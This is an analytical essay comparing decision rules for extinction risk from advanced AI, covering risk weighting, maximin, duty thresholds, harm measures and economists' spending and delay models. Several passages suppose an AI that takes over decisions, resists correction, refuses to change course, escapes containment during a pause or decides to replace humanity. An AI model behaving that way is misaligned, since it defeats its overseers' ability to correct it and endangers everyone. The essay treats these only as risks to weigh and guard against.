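In the government's choice, building guarantees a value of 0, with a 94% chance of gaining 100. Squaring the probability gives 0 + 0.94² × 100 = 88.4. Waiting is certain to be worth 90, so the government should wait. A government that maximises expected value would build if the risk of extinction were below 10%. Squaring probabilities lowers that threshold to 5.1%.

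For small risks, squaring roughly doubles the weight of the worst outcome, because 1 − (1 − p)² is close to 2p. A one in a million chance of extinction is weighted as about two in a million. The rule therefore always gives a possible catastrophe some weight, but it justifies enormous sacrifices to avoid a remote one only if the harm is enormous.

The result depends on what the official applies the formula to. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and the AI research would lower it by one in a million. An official who squares the probability that the world's 8 billion people survive values the research at (0.900001² − 0.9²) × 8 billion = 14,400 lives. That is more than the 8,000 that expected value gives, and the vaccinations are worth at most 1,000. But an official who applies the formula to the lives that the research itself saves gets (one in a million)² × 8 billion, or 0.008 lives. Risk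 aversion therefore supports the vaccinations only if the official is trying to avoid wasting the money rather than to avoid extinction. That concern is about the official's own record, not about how well things turn out for everyone.

Economists usually account for caution differently, by assuming that each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid extinction by AI, where θ measures how quickly that value falls. The calculation covers only θ = 1. Empirical estimates tend to be higher, and at higher values the planner would either not build transformative AI at all or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk. Under the usual formula with θ = 2, for example, going from today's consumption to unlimited wealth raises welfare only as much as losing half of today's consumption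 lowers it. With so little to gain from AI, even a small chance of losing everything can outweigh the benefits.

### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Risk aversion favours preventing extinction as long as extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew considers what follows if something worse is possible. In his model, a long future would contain 10 billion people at a time for a billion years, and they might live in extraordinary happiness or in unremitting pain, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life. The last column shows the weight of each future if r(p) = p^1.5:

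| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Although the happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one, the miserable one gets nearly five times as much weight. Continuing has an expected value of about 99 trillion but a risk-weighted value of about minus 1.1 trillion, so certain extinction would be better on the risk-weighted measure.

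Pettigrew then compares two imaginary charities. One lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other raises it by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The first charity makes the happy and miserable futures more probable in the same proportion, so a person with these weights should give to the second. This conclusion requires only moderate caution, since the same person would consider 35 new birds for certain about as good as an even chance of 100.

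Pettigrew doesn't say which of the two views to give up, so the argument is a warning about combining them. Many people will conclude that adding up pleasure and pain is the wrong way to value the future, or that morality isn't only about results. The result holds whatever the probability of extinction. It is much more sensitive to the probability of misery. If that were one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, the person in the table should give to the first charity. The first charity also soon becomes the better choice if both spend some of their money on making any future better, though someone who squares probabilities would need a much larger improvement to change their mind.

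A very cautious person also has better options than either charity. Work that makes a permanent tyranny less likely and a decent future more likely reduces the worst risk without killing anyone. No real organisation could arrange a painless end for everyone, and the available methods, such as wars, engineered diseases or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in misery. Pettigrew's result is therefore weak support for hastening extinction, but it shows that a rule adopted out of caution can make a one in 10 million chance of catastrophe determine the choice.

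Pettigrew extends the argument to people who aren't risk-averse. In one example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain, and if the leader falls, all will be badly hurt. Five would risk going on and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who decides for a group that might come to harm should give extra weight to its more cautious members. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so a donor who chooses for everyone should use a cautious risk function.

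This step causes a problem when the choice affects who exists. Pettigrew describes a coin-flip gamble that gives a person 12 units of wellbeing on heads and takes away 8 on tails. Ann is neutral about risk and Bob dislikes it. Under option A, Ann gets the gamble and Bob gets nothing. Under option B, Bob gets the gamble and Ann gets 1 unit for certain. Both prefer A. But total wellbeing is 13 or −7 under B and 12 or −8 under A, so anyone who adds up wellbeing before considering risk has to choose B. Pettigrew answers that any plausible decision theory would also choose B once it measures goodness by total wellbeing.

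Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means judging a gamble from each person's point of view before combining those judgments, rather than adding up everyone's wellbeing first. That method may fail when the choice affects who will exist, as it does when humanity's survival is at stake. Adding up wellbeing first still works in such cases, but respect for others' risk attitudes can't justify it. A donor can therefore still be cautious about the distant future, but can't easily claim to be cautious on behalf of the people who might live then.

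### Maximin when there are no probabilities

Under maximin, one chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This requires no probabilities, whereas Buchak's formula requires one for every outcome. Building the AI system could end in extinction (0) and waiting keeps the present (90), so the maximin choice is to wait.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers when regulators should use this rule. He thinks that Knightian uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, is real but rare. One of his examples is whether AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

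Sunstein builds on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, which Stephen Gardiner later applied to environmental policy. The conditions are that reliable probabilities aren't available, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could lead to an outcome that people can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. In his example, option A leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who doesn't know the odds should choose B, because the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

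Economists have objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the probabilities, which by definition they don't under uncertainty. He accepts a version of the objection when people know the range the probability falls in, such as 0.02% to 0.05%, because following maximin would then mean removing dangers known to be improbable.

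He sees serious problems with removing the worst case in three circumstances:

- **High costs and risks.** Removing every worst case from pandemics might require people to stay at home day after day.
- **Lost benefits or "miracles".** A ban on AI would give up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.
- **New uncertain risks.** The precaution could have dangers of its own, which nobody can assign probabilities to either.

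The second limit applies to AI more than to most technologies. Gardiner's condition about gains holds if a good AI future is worth 100 and the present is worth 90. It fails if AI could cure most diseases. People who expect the most from AI often expect the gravest dangers too. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends heavily to prevent even one of them, it might have no money left to address other very bad hazards that are 90% likely.

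Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise. He lists AI among the possible cases and accepts that people may take too many precautions.

The third limit exposes a deeper flaw in maximin, which is that comparing only the worst outcomes can leave out nearly everything people could do to prevent them. If waiting for AI leaves people exposed to extinction by nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, the worst outcome is 0 whether the government builds or waits, and maximin can't rank the two options. It also gives no reason to fund safety research that would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%, because the worst outcome is still extinction.

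When experts can agree on a range, a rule called α-maximin does better. As Buchak explains, it calculates an option's expected utility for each plausible set of probabilities, then takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest results, with a weight of α on the lowest and 1 − α on the highest. If the risk from the AI system is between 1% and 20%, building has an expected value between 80 and 99. A government with α = 0.5 values building at 89.5, just under the 90 for waiting, so it should wait.

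Under this version, lowering the risk has value, but the result depends heavily on which estimates count as plausible. Adding a single adviser who puts the risk at 95% lowers the bottom of the range from 80 to 5, and the combined value from 89.5 to 52. A government would need a standard for excluding advisers, because otherwise the most pessimistic adviser's estimate gets half the weight.

### Inscrutable grave risks

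De Luca-Baratta, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Social Robots, and the Mitigation of Risk*, tries to say exactly which decisions call for special caution. He calls a decision an "inscrutable grave risk scenario" if at least one possible outcome involves grave harm and the probabilities are impossible or nearly impossible to calculate. For example, a man on the roof of an abandoned building on a dark, foggy night can't work out the chance that a brick he throws will hit someone, but he knows the chance is zero if he doesn't throw it.

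De Luca-Baratta argues that in such cases people should choose the option that seems least likely to lead to the worst outcome. In all other cases they can maximise the good as usual. He considers the design of artificial general intelligence perhaps the gravest case, because it could end in extinction and nobody yet understands what motives such a system might have.

But the rule relies on knowledge that its second criterion rules out, because judging that one action is less likely than another to cause a disaster requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities. De Luca-Baratta also says that the rule doesn't apply if the precaution would have side effects bad enough to cancel out its benefits. This condition is easy to check with the brick, since keeping hold of it has no downside. With AI, a delay could also have grave consequences, and weighing them requires the calculation that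 the rule was meant to replace.

The class is also very wide. It includes whether self-driving cars should protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and whether the law should allow people to mistreat robots that look alive. In the second case, De Luca-Baratta recommends a ban because the possible harm to society is grave, even without evidence that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to one another. Almost any new technology could qualify by that standard. The two criteria are more useful for identifying decisions that need closer study than for making those decisions.

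### Duties with a risk threshold

A side constraint against killing innocent people is easy to apply to the bombing of Germany, where the deaths are certain. But nearly everything people do, including driving to the shops, carries some risk of killing someone, so a constraint that forbade all such risks would forbid ordinary life.

The usual answer is that a person may ignore the duty if the chance of breaking it is below some threshold, as some people ignore tiny probabilities in general. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, repeats the objection that a threshold takes no account of severity. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a company may test a car that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing one pedestrian. It may also release an AI system that has the same chance of killing everyone, although that amounts to 410,000 expected deaths.

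Barrington would keep small probabilities and round the expected violation instead. If a company rounds to the nearest tenth of a death, the car test's 0.00005 expected deaths round to zero, and the company can go ahead if the benefits are large enough. The AI system's expected deaths come to 410,000, and no benefit can justify it. When two options round to the same number, the company chooses the one with the higher expected value.

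Barrington's rule also handles cases in which every option is dangerous. Suppose two options each carry a serious risk of killing someone, and the one with a very slightly higher risk would cure billions of headaches. A simple threshold always requires taking the smaller risk, whatever benefits are lost. Under Barrington's rule, the two risks will almost certainly round to the same number, so the option that cures the headaches is better.

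Rounding limits extinction risk much more strictly than it first appears to. On the same scale, an act that could kill 8.2 billion people is acceptable only if its probability is below about 1 in 164 billion. Almost nobody could prove that an advanced AI system meets that standard. Barrington lets the size of the rounding unit depend on the context, so a larger unit could loosen the limit, but someone would then have to decide how many expected deaths are too few to matter.

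Barrington accepts another odd result. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing would kill Amber but save many other people. Otherwise, it would only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He mustn't fire if he knows the chamber is loaded, and he has no reason to fire if he knows it is empty. But if he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing Amber rounds to zero, and he ought to fire because he might save many lives. He should therefore do something he would certainly reject if he looked in the chamber. Barrington thinks this makes sense for someone who takes duties seriously, because Ronnie is both free to fire and has a reason to fire only when he is uncertain.

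A person could also split a risk the rule forbids into many smaller ones that each round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once someone has taken some risk. This solves the problem for one person, but not for a thousand companies that each count only the risks they take themselves.

The paper is mainly about rules for AI systems themselves. A system that maximises wellbeing might decide to replace humanity with a larger number of happier beings. Barrington argues that if a system ever aims to kill millions of people, it is far more likely that its designers gave it the wrong goals than that it has found a good reason. An absolute ban on such acts protects people in either case. But a government can't use a duty not to kill to work out how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that somebody else might cause.

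### Formal measures of harm

Laws often require companies to limit harm without defining it. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default, the level of wellbeing a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it causes them to be below the default and another action could have left them better off. The size of the harm is the gap between their actual wellbeing and either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower.

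The choice of default can determine whether the government should build AI. If the default is the present (90), waiting harms nobody. Building has a 6% chance of causing a loss of 90, so its expected harm is 5.4, and the government should wait. If the default is the good future (100), building still has an expected harm of 5.4, but waiting now has a 94% chance of depriving people of 10. Its expected harm is therefore 9.4, and the government should build. Two people can agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions if one considers AI's benefits a bonus and the other considers them part of the default.

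Beckers and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting the obvious way to measure harm to a society, which is to multiply each person's harm by its probability and add up the results.

Expected value doesn't match how people treat small risks. Suppose a driverless car has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash when it travels at the speed limit, and half that chance when it travels 20% slower. If a quick journey is worth 1, a slow one 0.9 and a fatal crash minus a million, the slower speed has the higher expected value, about 0.4 compared with 0. But people prefer the faster speed even when they know the numbers. Beckers and colleagues therefore replace each probability p with a weight w(p), which can be lower or higher than p.

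Beckers and colleagues use this to resolve a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Most people think that one death is worse than five million headaches, and that it is worse for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of dying than for one person to die. Yet they also think five million headaches are worse than that same risk, since they accept the risk of driving to buy painkillers. Beckers and colleagues answer that the risks only look the same, because people ignore the risk of driving, which they do every day, but exaggerate the risk in Norcross's other story, which involves poisonous gas.

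The second reason is fairness. A policy that is certain to harm one person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of a thousand people a one-in-a-thousand chance of that harm, but many people object more to the first. They also object if the people harmed all come from one poor minority. Beckers and colleagues add a penalty if the average harm to a group that society wants to protect exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. Curran's fairness objection similarly protects people who face a concentrated harm.

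Both changes describe people's reactions well, but they are unreliable guides to decisions about extinction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans gave too much weight to the danger of another attack and drove instead of flying, which led to more deaths. People could give extinction by AI too much weight because it is new and frightening, or too little because nobody has experienced it. The fairness penalty doesn't apply to extinction, because a disaster that kills everyone doesn't single out any group.

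If each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, adding up individual harms gives the same total for many separate risks of death as for a single catastrophe that kills everyone or nobody. Changing the weight given to that probability changes both totals equally. An analyst who thinks human extinction is worse than separate deaths has to add that judgement separately.

### How the rules compare

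The government's choice shows how much these rules differ. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which each would let the company build, first if the good future is worth 100 and then if it is worth a million:

| Rule | Good future worth 100 | Good future worth a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10% | 99.991% |
| Risk-weighted, squaring probabilities | 5.1% | 99.05% |
| Maximin | No risk | No risk |
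| Duty with a 1 in 10,000 threshold | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Duty, rounding to a tenth of a death | 1 in 164 billion | 1 in 164 billion |
| Least expected harm, default 90 | No risk | No risk |
| Least expected harm, default equal to the good future | 10% | 99.991% |

Risk-weighting gives extinction more weight than expected value does, but a large enough promised benefit can outweigh it almost as easily. If a good future is valued at a million, the rule would permit a 99% chance that everyone dies. A government could prevent this by capping the value it assigns to any future, though it would then have to justify the cap.

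Maximin and the measure of harm that starts from the present have the opposite weakness. No promise can change their verdict, but any imaginable path to extinction, even one with a probability of one in a trillion, is enough to stop the project. Barrington's rounding is nearly as strict. The simple threshold gives a moderate answer in both columns, but only by dismissing every risk below 1 in 10,000, as Buffon's rule does.

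Risk-weighting seems the best of these rules when the probability of a danger is roughly known, because it responds to both the size of the harm and every reduction in the risk. It works only if the government applies it to what happens to the world, and it still needs a separate limit on what one group may do to everyone else. Maximin is better suited to the rare cases where nobody can defend even a range of probabilities and choosing the safe option means giving up little. Few decisions about advanced AI are like this, because the people who want to build it expect to gain so much from it.

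## What the weighing implies for spending and delay

Economists have expressed AI risk in dollars to compare safety work with everything else a country could buy. They have also tried to estimate what people would lose if AI came later.

### The price of a 1% risk

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use roughly this figure, called the value of a statistical life, when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

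Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. The $100,000 is the total value of protecting all the remaining years of a person's life. Spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, it comes to between 6% and 12% of output a year. The calculation leaves out future generations.

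Jones uses Covid-19 as a precedent. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by shutting down ordinary activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, about nine times the lost output per person. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and Americans were responding to a danger they could already see.

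### Jones's spending model

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of T years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. If they spend x on safety, the risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes that share. In the baseline, the risk is 1% after ten years and money can remove half of it. Spending a full year's US GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk to 0.75%. People should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

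| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| As many future people count as there are people today | 29.5% |

Spending on reducing AI risk is highest when it is moderately effective. If it achieves little, people would rather spend the money on consumption, and if it achieves a lot, a small amount removes most of the risk.

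Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for these assumptions. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best whenever the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model, this happens if either the initial risk falls to 0.1% or the money becomes a fifth as effective. Jones concludes that the country should spend at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year.

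### What the money achieves

These shares conflict with the $10 million value of life. In the baseline, Americans give up 15.8% of GDP for ten years, a total of about $134,000 each. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 each at $10 million a life.

The cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model counts the lost consumption once, although people lose it in each of the ten years, and compares it with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. A life would have to be worth about $100 million to justify spending 15.8%. If a life is worth $10 million and all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best spending is zero. The best spending would also be zero in many more of the simulations.

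Spending 1% of GDP can still be justified after this correction, but that depends on how much risk the money removes. Spending 1% for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, it lowers the risk by about 0.033 points, but the baseline's assumptions about safety work are very pessimistic. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk by at least 1 in 100,000, which would make the money roughly 90 times as effective. At that rate, $1 billion saves an average of 3,400 of the 340 million people in the United States, a benefit worth $34 billion.

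Both figures for effectiveness, which economists call tractability, are guesses, yet the result of the calculation can range from spending nothing to spending hundreds of billions of dollars depending on this input. Tractability is also likely to fall as spending grows, because researchers run out of promising projects. The value-of-life calculation therefore supports spending the first few billion dollars much more strongly than spending a tenth of the economy.

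### How much risk a planner would accept

Jones takes it for granted that somebody will build the AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* also asks whether a benevolent planner would allow it. The model has four steps. Transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the world's important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals are harmful from the start with probability p₃. If they aren't, there is still a probability p₄ that it is not corrigible, meaning that it resists correction when its goals turn out to be wrong. The probability of doom is:

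p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a probability of 50%, this comes to 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. The second term covers later catastrophes. For example, an AI system might pursue rapid growth that slowly poisons the environment, and refuse to change course when people notice.

Without a takeover, human decisions hold the economy back and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it might grow by 30%. The planner has to decide how large a risk of immediate extinction that growth is worth. The answer depends mostly on θ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. The second column below gives the published results for a 3% discount rate, meaning that wellbeing counts for about 3% less with each year it lies in the future. The third column recalculates them with a different starting point:

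| θ | Highest acceptable risk | If today's consumption is 100 times the level at which life has no value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

When θ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make life. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value, so the life of someone who now spends $47,000 a year would lose all its value only if that spending fell to about $1. At θ = 1.5, people are then already at 99.5% of the ceiling, so AI can add almost nothing, and almost no risk is worth taking. If today's consumption were only 100 times that level, people would be at 90% of the ceiling and the planner would accept a risk 22 times as high.

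Estimates of θ are usually above 1, which favours caution, but they come from how people handle their own money. Nobody knows whether they also apply to how much extinction risk humanity should accept in exchange for wealth.

### What the planner would pay

If nobody can stop AI, the planner can still pay to make it safe. The paper measures willingness to pay as the largest fraction of consumption a person could lose every year, forever, in a future where AI is certain to be safe and still be as well off as in the risky future. These calculations use θ = 1, and the examples below again assume 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

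To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption each year. In an economy growing by 30% a year, this would leave people only about seven years behind where they would have been. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up 25%. Across all the growth and discount rates in the paper, the planner would give up at least 12% to remove those two risks, which is the basis for the claim that even low estimates justify "at least 10% of consumption each year".

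The paper links this claim to Yann LeCun's very low estimate. But the two 1% risks apply only after an AI takeover. In the paper's illustration of LeCun's view, the chance of a takeover is 0.5%, so the total risk is about 0.01%. At that risk, the willingness to pay falls from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%, or $80 a year for an average American. That would still raise around $27 billion a year in the United States alone. The paper cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

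Each of these amounts is the most the planner would pay to remove the risk completely. It would be a sensible budget only if the money could do that, so the result again depends on tractability.

### The deaths that come with waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, but it might be wise to wait for a better surgeon.

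His simplest model, a choice between launching now and never launching, accepts a risk of up to 97%. A second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and λ the rate at which research lowers the risk. People should wait until the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (λ + m₀)

At that point, another year of waiting would cost as many expected years of life through ordinary deaths as it would save by making the launch safer. The table gives the best delays for several initial risks:

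| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow progress in AI safety research can be a reason to launch sooner, because people would die while waiting for very small improvements. Someone who thinks the research is hopeless therefore can't justify a pause of a few years on that belief alone. They would also have to argue either that the risk is so high that nobody should ever launch, or that there is a reason to wait besides the lives of people now alive.

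However, the model overstates how many people die during short delays. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or about 205 million, die in the first year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is 62 million, or 0.76%. The model gets the average remaining lifetime right but puts too many deaths in the early years. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the death rate stays at 0.76%, people should launch when the risk reaches 6% instead of 19%. The best delay for an initial risk of 20% then grows from eight months to about 11 years.

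### Discounting the future

A discount rate also makes Bostrom's model more cautious, because most of the benefit is centuries of extra life. If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a 3% annual discount rate lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%. That limit rises to 72% if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, discounting can have the opposite effect by making a distant extinction matter less. With θ = 1.5 and 30% growth, a planner who discounts at 3% would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as this happened at least 196 years after the takeover. At 1%, the minimum is 613 years. An analyst who wants to justify either haste or caution can therefore do so largely by choosing the discount rate. Many philosophers think the wellbeing of people 196 years from now matters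 as much as that of people today, and on their view this planner's choice is indefensible.

### When a pause helps most

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to test. He therefore advises building the system quickly and deploying it slowly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. If the system is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause begins once the system is built and lasts about nine months.

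*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a model of a rapid takeoff in AI abilities. It measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over time. A one-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers this total by 0.117, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.12. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and a pause that begins after about month 16 raises the total, because by then the existing system is dangerous while people study it and less future risk remains to be prevented. If developers move computing power from building new systems to safety research during the pause, the benefit of pausing at the start more than doubles, to 0.255.

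The two results differ because they make different assumptions about the system during the pause. A late pause is better if researchers can contain the system and learn much more from it than from earlier systems, but an early pause is better if companies keep running it or it can escape. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows that a late pause can be better if stronger models make safety research productive enough.

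A pause can also fail to make AI any safer. Bostrom warns that it might push the work towards secretive or less careful developers, or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly when it ends. A temporary ban could become permanent. Supporters of a pause therefore need to show that research would continue during it and that rival developers would stop too.

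### Whose lives count

The best length of delay differs among people alive today. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's formula someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%, but someone with ten years left should accept 48%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch, since sick and poor people have less to lose and can't wait as long.

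The most common criticism of the paper is that it leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in an online discussion that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct or is the view he would endorse overall. The paper leaves the effect on future generations for later work and says its models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

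That defence makes the analysis depend on a condition that few people accept. Someone can care less about future generations than about people alive now without being indifferent to whether humanity continues. Suppose research lowers the risk by 10% a year. If humanity's survival matters as much as all the extra years that living people stand to gain, the highest risk at which people should launch immediately falls from 19% to 10%. If survival matters ten times as much, the limit is 2%. Someone can therefore reject most of Bostrom's early launches without counting 10^52 future lives.

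Developers may apply the selfish version anyway. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same trade-off, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to make the world safer. If a technique lowered the risk from 98% to 90%, a company using Bostrom's 97% limit would launch immediately instead of never launching.
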